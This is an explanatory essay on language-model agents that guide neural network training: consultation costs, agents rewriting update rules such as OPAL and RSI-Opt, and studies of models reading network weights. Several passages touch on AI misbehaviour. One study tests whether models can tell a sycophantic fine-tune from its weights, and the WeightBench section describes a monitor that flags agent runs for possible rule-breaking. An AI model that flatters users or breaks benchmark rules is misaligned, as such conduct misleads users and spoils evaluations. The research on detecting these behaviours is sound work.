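So waiting is a serious obstacle in small, fast runs and a minor one in a large run that consults the model only occasionally. Consulting it at every step is impractical because it would make Trinity Large's training 2.4 times as long. But if Arcee had accepted a 1% longer run, it could have fit in a 29-second consultation every 141 steps, or almost a thousand in total. If an agent had needed an hour each time, perhaps to run its own experiments, the same 1% would have allowed about eight consultations.

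A bigger model doesn't always take longer per step, though, because step time depends on the number of active parameters and on how many tokens each GPU processes, and a lab with enough GPUs can spread the batch more thinly. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) optimistically estimates about 2.1 seconds per step for one configuration, so a 29-second consultation would last as long as about 14 steps. The paper also notes that when a lab has plenty of GPUs but faces a deadline, the main constraint becomes the time it takes to run the steps one after another. Waiting for consultations would be a bigger problem for such a lab than for Arcee.

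### How soon a decision has to come

Many decisions that people make during large runs can take longer than a training step. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes training a 375-billion-parameter model over 450,000 steps. Every 30 minutes, a monitoring program checks the recent losses. If the loss has stayed too high for ten steps in a row, the program returns the run to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. If that doesn't help, an engineer decides how much further back to go.

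At one point, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times and ran into trouble each time. It got past the problem only after it went back to a checkpoint 500 steps earlier. The developers had deliberately set no limit on these restarts so that repeated failures would alert an engineer. If the half-hourly monitor triggered all of the attempts, they could have taken most of a day. A language model could spend several minutes on a decision like this and still save time.

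Preventing a jump in the loss would require a much faster response. In the K2-Horizon run, the overall size of the gradient gave a signal only in the last ten steps before a jump, and the developers suspect that even this signal was part of the jump. At Trinity Large's pace, ten steps take more than three minutes, enough for a short consultation. In the ResNet-18 runs, ten steps took 0.07 seconds.

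Training can also continue while an agent thinks, as it does with some agents that rewrite update rules, but the network will have changed by the time the agent decides. An answer that took 29 seconds would be one or two steps out of date for Trinity Large and thousands of steps out of date for ResNet-18.

### What a consultation costs besides time

The owner of a large cluster pays for it even while it waits. The Decoder puts the cost of Trinity Large at roughly $20 million. Spread over 33 days, that is about $7 a second, which is probably an overestimate because the sum likely covered more than the GPUs for this run. A 29-second wait would cost up to about $200, compared with a fee of about 10 cents for an Opus consultation in GradReason.

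Consulting the language model at every step would cost about $13,500 in fees over the whole run and up to $28 million in idle GPU time. Consulting it every 1,000 steps would cost about $13 in fees and up to $28,000 in idle GPU time.

For small runs, the language model's fee matters more than the idle hardware. GradReason's runs each used a single consumer graphics card. If that card cost a dollar an hour, the ordinary recipe, which took six minutes, would cost about 10 cents. The fee for using Opus in the run was almost seven times as much.

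The consulted model also uses computation. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of Opus 5.5, but suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and reads and writes 20,000 tokens per consultation. Each consultation would take about $4 \times 10^{15}$ operations, less than a two-thousandth of one Trinity Large step. The model would have to process about 50 million tokens to use as much computation as one step.

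This holds only if the language model works from summaries. If it read all 400 billion weights as text, at four tokens each, one reading would take about a quarter of the computation used for pretraining. GradReason avoids this by showing the language model only what its analysis code prints, up to 10,000 characters at a time. The cap on consultations and requests also keeps the fee from growing with the size of the network.

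The analysis code still needs access to the weights, which can be difficult to move. GradReason copies ten sets of weights and ten sets of gradients into main memory. For ViT-Tiny, which has 5.4 million parameters, this takes about 430 megabytes. For the largest K2-Horizon model, it would take about 30 terabytes, enough to fill the main memory of 19 of the machines that trained it. A single set of weights at the same precision would take 1.5 terabytes, almost all of one machine's main memory.

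Moving the data within a fast cluster can be quick. Each K2-Horizon machine has network connections that can carry 400 gigabytes per second, so at full speed one set of weights could arrive in about four seconds. Storage can be much slower. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning based on work with two eight-GPU machines, warns that saving a checkpoint to network storage can take more than 20 minutes, which is the time of about 60 Trinity Large steps.

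In a large run, each GPU holds only a share of the weights, so it is often better to run a program on those GPUs than to move the weights to the program. The program can average copies of each share, or measure how much the share has changed, without assembling the whole network in one place. The language model would then receive only a few summary numbers.

A model could also work from the checkpoints that developers already save, which K2-Horizon's developers did about every 250 steps. The averaging that Opus chose is feasible at this scale, since K2-Horizon's developers averaged four late checkpoints of their largest model before the next stage of training, as they had planned.

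Finally, checking whether a decision worked takes time. In GradReason, Opus saved 32.8% of epochs but only 22.5% of GPU time, and most of that gap came from the checks and the recording of gradients. Checking can take far longer when the model being trained is learning to carry out tasks over many turns, because it has to attempt whole tasks each time. *What Broke & Why* puts the time for one such evaluation at about 72 training steps. If a language model were consulted every 1,000 steps, running an evaluation after each consultation would lengthen the run by about 7%, many times the delay from waiting for the consulted model at Trinity Large's pace.

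## Language models that write the update rule

A language model can avoid much of the trouble with numbers and delay by writing the update rule, a few lines of code that can set every value in every update and keep running while the model works on the next version. In October 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a language-model agent rewrite the rule repeatedly during a single training run, usually with better results than the fixed recipe it started from. Whether such an agent controls gradient descent depends on how much of each update comes from the rule rather than the gradient.

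### Learned optimizers and program search

Researchers had already automated the design of update rules without language models. One approach is to train a neural network to do the optimizer's job. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest attempt, made at Google. For each parameter, a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units takes in the gradient and its running averages and outputs the change to that parameter. A larger network sets the weights of these tiny networks, using information such as the loss and the fraction of the training run completed.

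Training VeLO on a wide range of small tasks took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip). It beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks, and was more than four times as fast on about half of them. It fell behind ordinary optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters and in runs of more than about 200,000 steps, both far beyond what it was trained on.

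*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) then tested VeLO on four tasks from a standard benchmark, against five ordinary optimizers with default settings. VeLO wasn't consistently better or faster. It was also sensitive to the one setting it needs, the expected number of training steps. On one task it reached the target loss in time only when the researchers set this to 75% of the full number of steps, and on another only when they set it to the full number.

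The other approach searches for a formula. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, wrote AdamW as a short program, made random changes to its lines, and kept building on the variants that trained small networks best. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, and the whole effort took about 3,000 TPU-days. After simplification, the result was a rule called Lion:

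$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left[\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t) + \lambda\theta_t\right], \qquad m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t.$$

The sign is normally +1 or −1, so every parameter moves the same distance, apart from weight decay. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps only one running average.

VeLO and Lion respond to the gradients they receive, but how they respond is fixed before the run starts. A method in *Towards Dynamic Interleaving Optimizers* instead switches between optimizers during training, using statistical models to predict which will do best next. It still chooses among existing optimizers, whereas a language model can write a new one.

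### How OPAL works

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe the MIT system, OPAL ("optimizer with an agent in the loop"), in *Reactive Optimizers*. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and revised two programs, one that measures training and one that is the update rule.

The agent needs the measuring program because the raw weights and gradients would not fit in its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. The agent chooses which summary statistics to compute, such as the size of each layer's gradient, the size of an update relative to the weights it changes, and the cosine between consecutive gradients. A negative cosine suggests that the steps are overshooting, because each gradient points partly against the previous one.

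Training begins with an existing recipe. At each decision point, the agent reads the latest measurements and the history of the run, and can then edit either program or leave both alone. Training continues with any new code, and the agent can see the results at the next decision point. The agent isn't specially trained for this job and has no memory of other runs.

In one run, OPAL trained a 125-million-parameter language model on Amharic text for 64,626 updates, and its agent made a decision every 323 updates. The agent started with AdamW and moved 48 weight matrices to Muon at its first decision. At update 1,615 it halved the peak learning rates. At update 6,783 it made Muon average over more past gradients, but the loss rose and the weights grew, so it reversed the change at the next decision. It edited its programs at ten of its 200 decisions, and the last edit came about a fifth of the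 way through the run.

The agents also ran small experiments during training. In an image-generation run, the agent alternated between 1.5 and 2 times the official learning rate for a few hundred updates each, compared how fast the loss fell, and chose the higher rate.

In another run, the agent found a rounding problem. The entries of the token embedding were about 15 in size, where neighbouring values in the 16-bit format are 0.0625 apart, so any change smaller than about 0.03 was rounded away. More of each update would have been lost as the learning rate fell, so the agent switched only that matrix to higher precision.

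### OPAL against fixed recipes

Bai and colleagues scored the Amharic models by the number of bits needed to encode an unseen sentence, so lower is better. The official recipe scored 83.48, and OPAL, starting from the same recipe, scored 81.11. But the official learning rate was a poor fit for Amharic. A search over four other values found that a rate twenty times the official one scored 80.89 without an agent. Starting from the recipe with that rate, OPAL scored 80.73.

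The agent got about nine-tenths of the benefit of the search in one run, while the search took four. It improved on the tuned recipe by only a further 0.2%. OPAL is therefore most useful to someone who can do only one run and has no good recipe for it.

The image-generation results are consistent with this. The researchers scored images by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better). On LightningDiT, OPAL improved the score from 5.15 to 4.33 without guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of the requested category. With guidance, the score improved from 2.18 to 1.83. LightningDiT's official recipe uses AdamW, and the agent's first edit moved 196 matrices to Muon. The comparison included no fixed recipe with Muon, so the effect of that switch alone is unknown. On RAEv2, whose official recipe already uses a variant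 of Muon, the improvement was smaller, from 3.39 to 3.19.

OPAL improved less than on other tasks on a public benchmark for training a 162-million-parameter language model, where many people had already tuned recipes and there was less left to gain. When the researchers changed the language of the data or cut the batch size to a quarter, OPAL matched or beat the best of five leaderboard recipes.

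Two experiments tested problems that a fixed recipe might not anticipate. In the first, the researchers inserted four stretches of random images and labels into an image classifier's training data without telling the agent. OPAL's test accuracy fell by 50 points in the first stretch and 66 in the second, about as much as with the fixed optimizers. The agent then tried reducing the influence of high losses, then limiting the size of gradients, and finally wrote a gate that holds back any batch whose loss is far above that of recent clean batches. Accuracy fell by 12 points in the third stretch and did not fall in the fourth. The fixed optimizers that limited gradient size still lost 28 to 76 points in each stretch.

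In the second experiment, 10% of the training images were mislabeled throughout training. A network that trains long enough memorizes these wrong labels, which makes it less accurate on new images.

| Method | Test accuracy | Mislabeled training images given their wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, full run | 73.5% | 100% |
| AdamW, stopped early | 72.9% | 19.4% |
| AdamW with averaged weights | 77.5% | 14.2% |
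| OPAL | 78.6% | 3.7% |

OPAL combined rising learning rates with weight averaging, which Opus also chose in GradReason. OPAL is 1.1 points more accurate than AdamW with averaging.

Bai and colleagues ran most experiments once and a few three times, so small leads like this one are uncertain. Lu, Sun and Lin (2026), in *RSI-Opt*, ran the wrong-label task three times with a similar agent, also based on Opus 5.5. Its accuracy averaged 78.7%, almost the same as OPAL's, but with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the average was 72.5%, slightly below the fixed recipe.

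How much OPAL slows training depends mostly on whether training waits for the agent's decisions. When training stopped for every decision, runs took 1.30 to 4.39 times as long as normal. When it continued and picked up the new code later, runs took 1.01 to 1.14 times as long, and the extra time came from running the agent's code. But the delay in picking up new code sometimes caused problems. In the LightningDiT run, the agent wrote the same new diagnostics three times because the first two versions arrived too late to be used.

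The agent's roughly 100 decisions in that run cost $6.42 in fees, compared with about $510 for GPU time. Bai and colleagues concede that any such agent would be impractical if measured by computation instead of money. That seems too pessimistic for a run of this size. With the earlier assumptions of 100 billion active parameters and 20,000 tokens per consultation, 100 decisions take about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The run used 74 hours of H100 time, or about $7 \times 10^{19}$ operations at 250 trillion per second, which is more than 150 times as many. A bigger obstacle for large models is that OPAL doesn't yet support training with the weights split across GPUs.

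### Whether the agent has to keep deciding

Since OPAL starts every run without memories of earlier ones, it may have to rediscover the same tricks each time. Lu and colleagues' system, RSI-Opt, carries lessons from one run to the next. The agent that directs training begins with a prompt, a playbook of written advice, a library of tested optimizer code and a schedule of decisions. A second agent reads the records of earlier runs and rewrites these materials, but the language model's weights don't change.

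The second agent produced 20 new versions over five generations, using three small training tasks. Lu and colleagues tested the final version on these and on six unfamiliar tasks, three in machine learning and three in physics. They scored each result as its improvement over the fixed recipe, divided by the recipe's standard deviation across random seeds. This can make small gains look large. On one image-generation task, a fall in error from 0.1700 to 0.1619 scored about +20 because the fixed recipe's results hardly varied.

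The most informative comparisons come from removing the agent at different points. In some runs, the researchers used the agent's first update rule throughout, and the agent made no later decisions.

| What set the update rule | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar machine-learning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe | 0 | 0 |
| Library code, with no agent | +9.71 | −21.80 |
| Agent without lessons, first rule only | +10.72 | +6.35 |
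| Agent without lessons, 20 decisions | +10.48 | +8.71 |
| Agent with lessons, first rule only | +14.56 | +6.82 |
| Agent with lessons, 20 decisions | +14.33 | +8.23 |

The later decisions added nothing on familiar tasks and helped somewhat on unfamiliar ones, although three runs per task leave a lot of uncertainty about that improvement. They helped much more on one physics problem, where the error fell from 0.055 under the first rule to 0.0015 after all 20 decisions.

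The library code worked badly on unfamiliar tasks without an agent. One image classifier reached 35% accuracy, compared with 56% for the fixed recipe. So most of the agent's value in these tests came from fitting a rule to the task near the start of the run. That is closer to what an experienced engineer does before training than to adjusting each step.

The lessons helped the two GPT models but not Opus 5.5. Across all six unfamiliar tasks, GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.36 to +3.11 and GPT-6.1's from +0.80 to +4.30, while Opus 5.5's fell slightly, from +5.22 to +4.87. Perhaps the playbook contained little that was new to Opus. Later versions of the playbook also contained more and more recipes for the three training tasks, and Opus did best on the unfamiliar machine-learning tasks with a first-generation version.

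Agents included Muon or a similar rule in 79% of the final programs they wrote with the lessons. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their agents with a standard fixed combination of Muon and AdamW, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from adapting to each run and how much from replacing an older optimizer with a newer one.

### Agents that design rules or run whole training jobs

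Language models can also finish writing the update rule before training starts. In *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), agents in four roles propose ideas, turn them into programs, test the programs and review the results. The agents write the programs in a small special-purpose language, and a compiler rejects invalid ones before they waste training time.

The best rule they found, RS-MR, resembles Muon but first evens out the rows of each matrix, then shrinks the update in blocks where it disagrees with recent gradients. On a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, RS-MR reached 0.7984 bits per byte of text (lower is better), against 0.8029 for Muon, 0.8984 for AdamW and 0.9201 for Lion. The test used 3.15 billion tokens, so RS-MR's lead of about 0.6% over Muon may not hold in longer runs.

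Other agents run whole training jobs. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 hours and four GPUs to design and train a language model from scratch, with no internet access. The models were scored on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each position, so lower is better. Opus 5.5's model reached 12.77, compared with 14.17 for a published human recipe on the same hardware. Four of the 11 agents beat the human recipe.

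Opus trained a smaller model and used about half as much computation as the human recipe. It also chose Muon instead of AdamW, halved the batch size, and lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 40% of training, compared with the last 1.3% in the human recipe. Part of its advantage probably comes from planning for 12 hours of training, since the human recipe was designed for a much longer run.

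Agents had a harder time with reinforcement learning. When the task was to train a coding agent, Opus scored 0.533 and the human recipe 0.539, a difference too small to be meaningful. Some of the weaker agents lost updates to 16-bit rounding, the problem that OPAL's agent had caught.

The companies that build leading models also report growing use of agents. According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that might take a skilled researcher a few days. Neither statement means that a language model is choosing parameter changes, because an agent can write all the code for a training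 run that still uses AdamW or Muon to compute the updates.

### Direction and handling

The gradient gives the direction of an update, meaning which changes to the parameters would lower the loss. The update rule, which OPAL's agent controls, determines how to use the gradient, including how far to move, how much to smooth out noise, and when to speed up or slow down.

Li and colleagues' general formula for an update makes this easier to see:

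$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t U_t, \qquad U_t = D_t \odot S_t \odot P_t + R_t.$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. $D_t$ is the basic direction, $S_t$ and $P_t$ rescale and reshape it, and $R_t$ covers extras such as weight decay. A designer can set $D_t$ to the raw gradient, its running average, its sign or Muon's version of it, all of which are computed from the gradient. Weight decay doesn't depend on the gradient, but it only pulls parameters towards zero.

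It is tempting to say that the gradient decides which way each individual parameter moves. That is true of the barest form of gradient descent, but not always of Muon. Suppose the running sum of gradients for a small matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{which Muon turns into}\quad UV^\top \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.996 & -0.091 \\ 0.091 & 0.996 \end{pmatrix}.$$

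The top-right entry has changed sign, so that parameter moves in the opposite direction from the one its own gradients would give. The step as a whole still lowers the loss if it is small enough and the running sum reflects the current gradient, because multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives a positive total, about 11. Muon can therefore move single parameters against their own gradients, but it still depends on the gradient to determine which steps are improvements.

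Nothing in the final update program from the Amharic run refers to Amharic. If the program were used to train a new network on Swahili text, the result would be a Swahili model, because all the knowledge of the language comes through the gradients.

Handling can still have large effects on the result. In the wrong-label experiment, every method trained on the same images, yet the full AdamW run memorized all the wrong labels and OPAL's network gave only 3.7% of them. High learning rates and averaging favour patterns that recur across many examples over details of single examples. So the agent influenced what kind of thing the network retained, but it couldn't use these tools to select a particular fact or habit.

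The gate that OPAL's agent wrote for the corrupted data is a harder case, because it does determine what the network learns. When it discards a batch, nothing in that batch affects the weights. But discarding a whole batch amounts to data selection, which is still indirect control.

The gate was also a crude form of selection. It depended only on the loss, which can be high because the data are nonsense or because they contain something new. A language model trained only on English might have a high loss on its first batch of Amharic, and a gate like this could block the text the model most needed to learn from. The gate worked in the experiment because whole batches were corrupted at once. In the wrong-label experiment, the bad examples were spread among good ones, so a typical batch wouldn't have stood out. The agent would have to look at the examples themselves to tell whether they were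 nonsense or something new.

The update program could in principle do far more. In RSI-Opt, it receives the gradients and changes the parameters in place, so an agent could directly control a chosen weight by adding a line of only a few tokens that sets its value. The hard part is knowing which weight to change and what value to give it, and statistics such as gradient sizes and cosines don't provide this.

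## Whether language models can read weights

An agent that can write any value into a network's weights still has to know what that value would do. The third premise is that a language model can't find this out from the weights. People who call weights unreadable may mean any of three things:

1. A single weight has no meaning on its own.
2. No one can tell from the weights what the network does.
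3. No one can tell from the weights what a change to them would do.

The complaint that a neural network's weights look like meaningless numbers goes back at least to 1988, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made a version of it in a new edition of their book *Perceptrons*. *Reading Made-Up Minds* explains that the complaint has mattered so much for training because, if the weights look meaningless, training seems to be the only way to program a network.

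Direct control depends mostly on predicting the effects of changing the weights. Anyone who has the weights can easily check the effect on a particular input by running the network before and after a change and comparing the outputs, but it is hard to predict the effect on the many inputs that nobody has tried.

### A network with six weights

A network small enough to check by hand shows where the difficulty comes from. It takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has two hidden units (neurons between the input and the output), which replace negative values with zero:

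$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 = |x_1 - x_2|.$$

The weights into the first unit are 1 and −1, the weights into the second are −1 and 1, and both output weights are 1. The network computes the distance between its inputs.

Swapping neurons doesn't change what a network computes. Swapping the two hidden units here changes the sign of all four input weights, so two networks that compute the same thing can have 1 and −1 in the same position, and no single weight represents "distance".

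The number of equivalent arrangements grows quickly with network size. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units, like some of those in the experiments below, has about $10^{178}$ equivalent orderings of its hidden units. This mainly makes it harder to find a known weight in a new network, since following the connections gives the same answer whatever the order of the units.

The weights also don't determine what the inputs mean. The same six numbers could measure how far a paddle is from a ball or how far a room is from its target temperature.

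The effect of a change also depends on the inputs. Suppose someone sets the weight from $x_1$ to the first unit to zero. The output is still 3 for inputs of 2 and 5, but it drops from 3 to 0 for inputs of 5 and 2. A tester who tried only pairs with the larger number second would conclude that the change was harmless.

A reader can work through every case in a network with six weights. For larger networks, no known method is both fast and always reliable. *naturally learned behaviors in deep mlps resist detection* points out that finding the input that maximizes such a network's output is NP-hard in general, although networks trained in the ordinary way may be easier than the worst case.

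### The first reading experiments

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify small networks from their weights. They use the term "weight-space programming" for reading, editing or writing another network's weights without gradients. They printed each network's weights as text, one input unit per line, and asked GPT-6 Astra in ordinary language what the network had learned to do.

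*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarizes the MIT team's results and describes a replication with Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu trained new networks for the reading tests, wrote the grading rules before asking any questions, and repeated most questions three to five times per network. The MIT team made one to four attempts at most tasks and gave no grading rules.

| Question | Astra, MIT study | Opus 5.5, Kundu's replication |
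|---|---|---|
| Which game does this network play? | 4 of 4 networks | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Which shape does this network draw? | 3 of 3 networks | 9 of 15 attempts |
| Which language did this text model learn? | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Which of two models is sycophantic, from weights alone? | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
| The same, with attention patterns | 3 of 3 pairs | 6 of 6 attempts |

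The two studies used different networks, so the table doesn't rank the two language models.

The networks that played games or drew shapes had roughly 14,000 to 28,000 weights, and the language models read them without tools. The shape-drawing networks were small diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture. Astra identified their circles, squares and triangles but drew them as outlines, although the networks produced filled shapes. Opus mistook all the circle networks for generators of handwritten digits, and one of its nine successes counted only because its answer mentioned a ring.

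The text models had about 7 million weights and had learned Python code, English or romaji (Japanese in Latin letters). The researchers removed the layers that connect each network to characters. The language models could use Python to calculate with the remaining weights, but Kundu didn't let Opus run any part of the network.

Opus answered "English" every time, so its five correct answers are little evidence that it can read weights. Its calculations suggested that the Python model used far more distinct characters than the other two, which was a real clue, but Opus explained it away.

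Opus did much better at finding structure. Each text model had an attention head that copies earlier patterns. If "B" followed "A" before and "A" appears again, this head helps predict "B". Opus looked for it by multiplying the right matrices, and its answer included the main copying head in all 15 runs. Astra had listed exactly the right heads in all three MIT models.

The sycophancy test is the most relevant to training, because sycophancy is a behaviour a lab might want to change. Both studies used fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model. In each of Kundu's pairs, one version had learned to give the correct answer and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested.

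Astra failed when it had only the weights but succeeded on all three pairs once it could see attention patterns on prompts it wrote itself. These patterns show which earlier words each head draws on, so a head that draws on the user's suggestion is easy to spot.

Opus succeeded without them. For each attention head, it calculated how strongly the head would copy an answer label such as "B" from the prompt to the output. From each pair, it chose the model whose later heads copied labels more. This calculation requires the vocabulary and the embeddings, which Kundu had supplied, and about half of the multiple-choice questions in training used letters as labels. There were also only three pairs, so random guessing would get them all right one time in eight. The method probably wouldn't catch a chat model that praises bad business plans, because praise has no short list of labels to copy.

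### Telling reading from guessing

A model could answer correctly by reading the weights or by guessing what researchers usually train. Several follow-up studies altered the networks to try to distinguish the two.

Astra and Opus do get information from the weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeated the MIT tests in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute, and each model named the game correctly 12 times out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the values within each weight matrix, both models fell to chance. Kundu included ten untrained networks in the tests, and Opus recognized all ten as untrained.

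Language models also guess what a network does when its numbers of inputs and outputs look familiar. Kundu trained networks on four simple control problems and padded them all to eight inputs and four outputs, so that a model couldn't identify the problem from the network's size. Networks for LunarLander, a well-known landing problem, have the same size, and Opus answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts.

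Kundu tried again with ten inputs and five outputs. These dimensions happened to match another benchmark, which Opus gave as its answer 21 times out of 28. The other seven answers were correct, and they were the only ones in which Opus found that some inputs were unused. In one of them, it reasoned that an unused input gets no gradient, so its weights should still have the exact relationships they had before training. It counted six inputs in use and identified the right problem.

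Kundu also reordered the hidden units of the game networks, and Opus named the game in 6 of 8 attempts, about as often as before. But this test is easy to pass, because Opus relied heavily on which inputs had the largest weights, and reordering the units doesn't change that. The inputs were the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, and Opus matched the bytes with large weights to published maps of what each byte stores. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but recalled no map that fitted them, and it got the game wrong every time.

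Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, calls this mixture "local arithmetic plus dataset priors". Ahmed gave Opus the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but no tools and no dataset or class names.

Ahmed had stopped one network after three updates, and Opus correctly calculated that number from a running average. The average starts at 1 and keeps nine-tenths of its old value at each update, so $0.9^3 = 0.729$ of the starting value remains after three updates.

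The names were less reliable. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Opus found that outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 belong together and correctly called them vehicles, but these are also the vehicles' positions in the standard class order. When Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, Opus found the new group but still named its members by the standard order. It mislabeled automobile as deer and truck as horse, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

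Another network sorted satellite pictures into six kinds of land with 99.57% accuracy. Opus misidentified it as a classifier of animal photographs. A feature that responded to dark green favoured the output for trees, and Opus labelled that output "frog".

Some of this is unavoidable because the weights don't include the names of the outputs. But someone who traced the features from the image to the output might be able to tell a forest from a frog. Opus reported that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the layers between them. Ahmed ran most tests only once. Following 125,000 weights in a single reply without a calculator may also be too much for any reader.

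*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) lets models do calculations. The ten reading tasks include finding copying heads and using the change in a model's weights to work out what it learned from fine-tuning. A monitor records attempts to run the network. The benchmark generates new networks and reorders or rotates their hidden units so that models can't rely on remembered positions of particular weights.

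On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.928 on these tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 0.744, and DeepSeek's v4-flash scored 0.470. The true scores may be higher, because runs flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until someone reviews them. Even with reordering, an agent could still guess by recognizing a familiar game from the number of inputs and outputs, as Opus tried to do with LunarLander.

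### Seeing the board but missing the rules

Even a model that reads the weights may use only a small part of the network. The MIT game networks take a 10-by-10 board as input, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. The prompt identifies which inputs are which. Inputs that are never active keep their small starting weights, so the first layer is close to a map of where each kind of object appeared during training.

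People can read this map as well. Sean Goedecke argued in the essay *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026) that the models' performance is less remarkable than it looks. Goworek and colleagues describe how Goedecke turned the first layer into a heatmap with a few lines of code. Breakout's paddle and Pac-Man's maze are easy to see in such heatmaps.

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games to test whether Astra could read more than this. Astra recovered the layout in every run. One network had learned to use only six of the nine holes in a game of Whac-A-Mole, and Astra found exactly those six.

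Astra usually missed the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by pressing the "do nothing" button, but Astra thought that stepping on the mole was enough. In a second game, it never noticed that a spaceship fires the bullets the player has to dodge. It did work out a rule in one of three runs on a shooting game. Because the player never leaves the middle row, it reasoned that the "up" and "down" buttons must do something other than move, perhaps fire.

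The size of the networks doesn't explain these failures. Astra and Opus each translated another game network, with 20,486 weights, into ordinary Python code without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions the researchers tested. But Astra had written that network itself, with a planned purpose for each part and only 815 nonzero weights. Gradient descent gives nearly every weight a small nonzero value, and ordinary training doesn't confine each job to a few weights of its own.

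Language models have only recently become able to read even the layout. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 networks right, so the limits found in November 2026 may not last long.

### How tangled trained networks are

Reading past the first layer would be easier if each neuron responded to only one thing, but for years most researchers thought that neurons didn't. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes a common explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons.

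Two neurons can hold three concepts, for example, with the patterns

$$(1,\; 0), \qquad (-0.5,\; 0.87), \qquad (-0.5,\; -0.87).$$

To detect a concept, a later neuron multiplies each of the two neurons' current values by the matching number in the concept's pattern, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first concept is present, the totals for the three concepts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the first registers. If the first two are both present, each registers at half strength. The scheme works well when concepts rarely occur together. But the first of the two neurons helps represent all three concepts, so its activity is hard to interpret on its own.

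Early attempts to explain neurons seemed to confirm this. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. Its best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. On this account, neurons learn during training to respond to related features rather than arbitrary ones.

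In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job and 7% have two related ones, counting positive and negative activity separately. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against treating this as a rise from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison, but the two figures use different standards, since it is easier for a neuron to have one main meaning than to have a short explanation that predicts its activity.

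Research at Anthropic supports part of Cammarata's argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, makes the model more likely to output the word "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to unrelated subjects but has a single effect on the output.

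The neuron also shows why being able to read part of a model isn't enough to predict the effect of changing it. Someone who switched it off to remove knowledge of the hacking tool might make the model worse at naming the Gospel's author. The model might also keep the knowledge, because Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so someone could still trace the fact across them.

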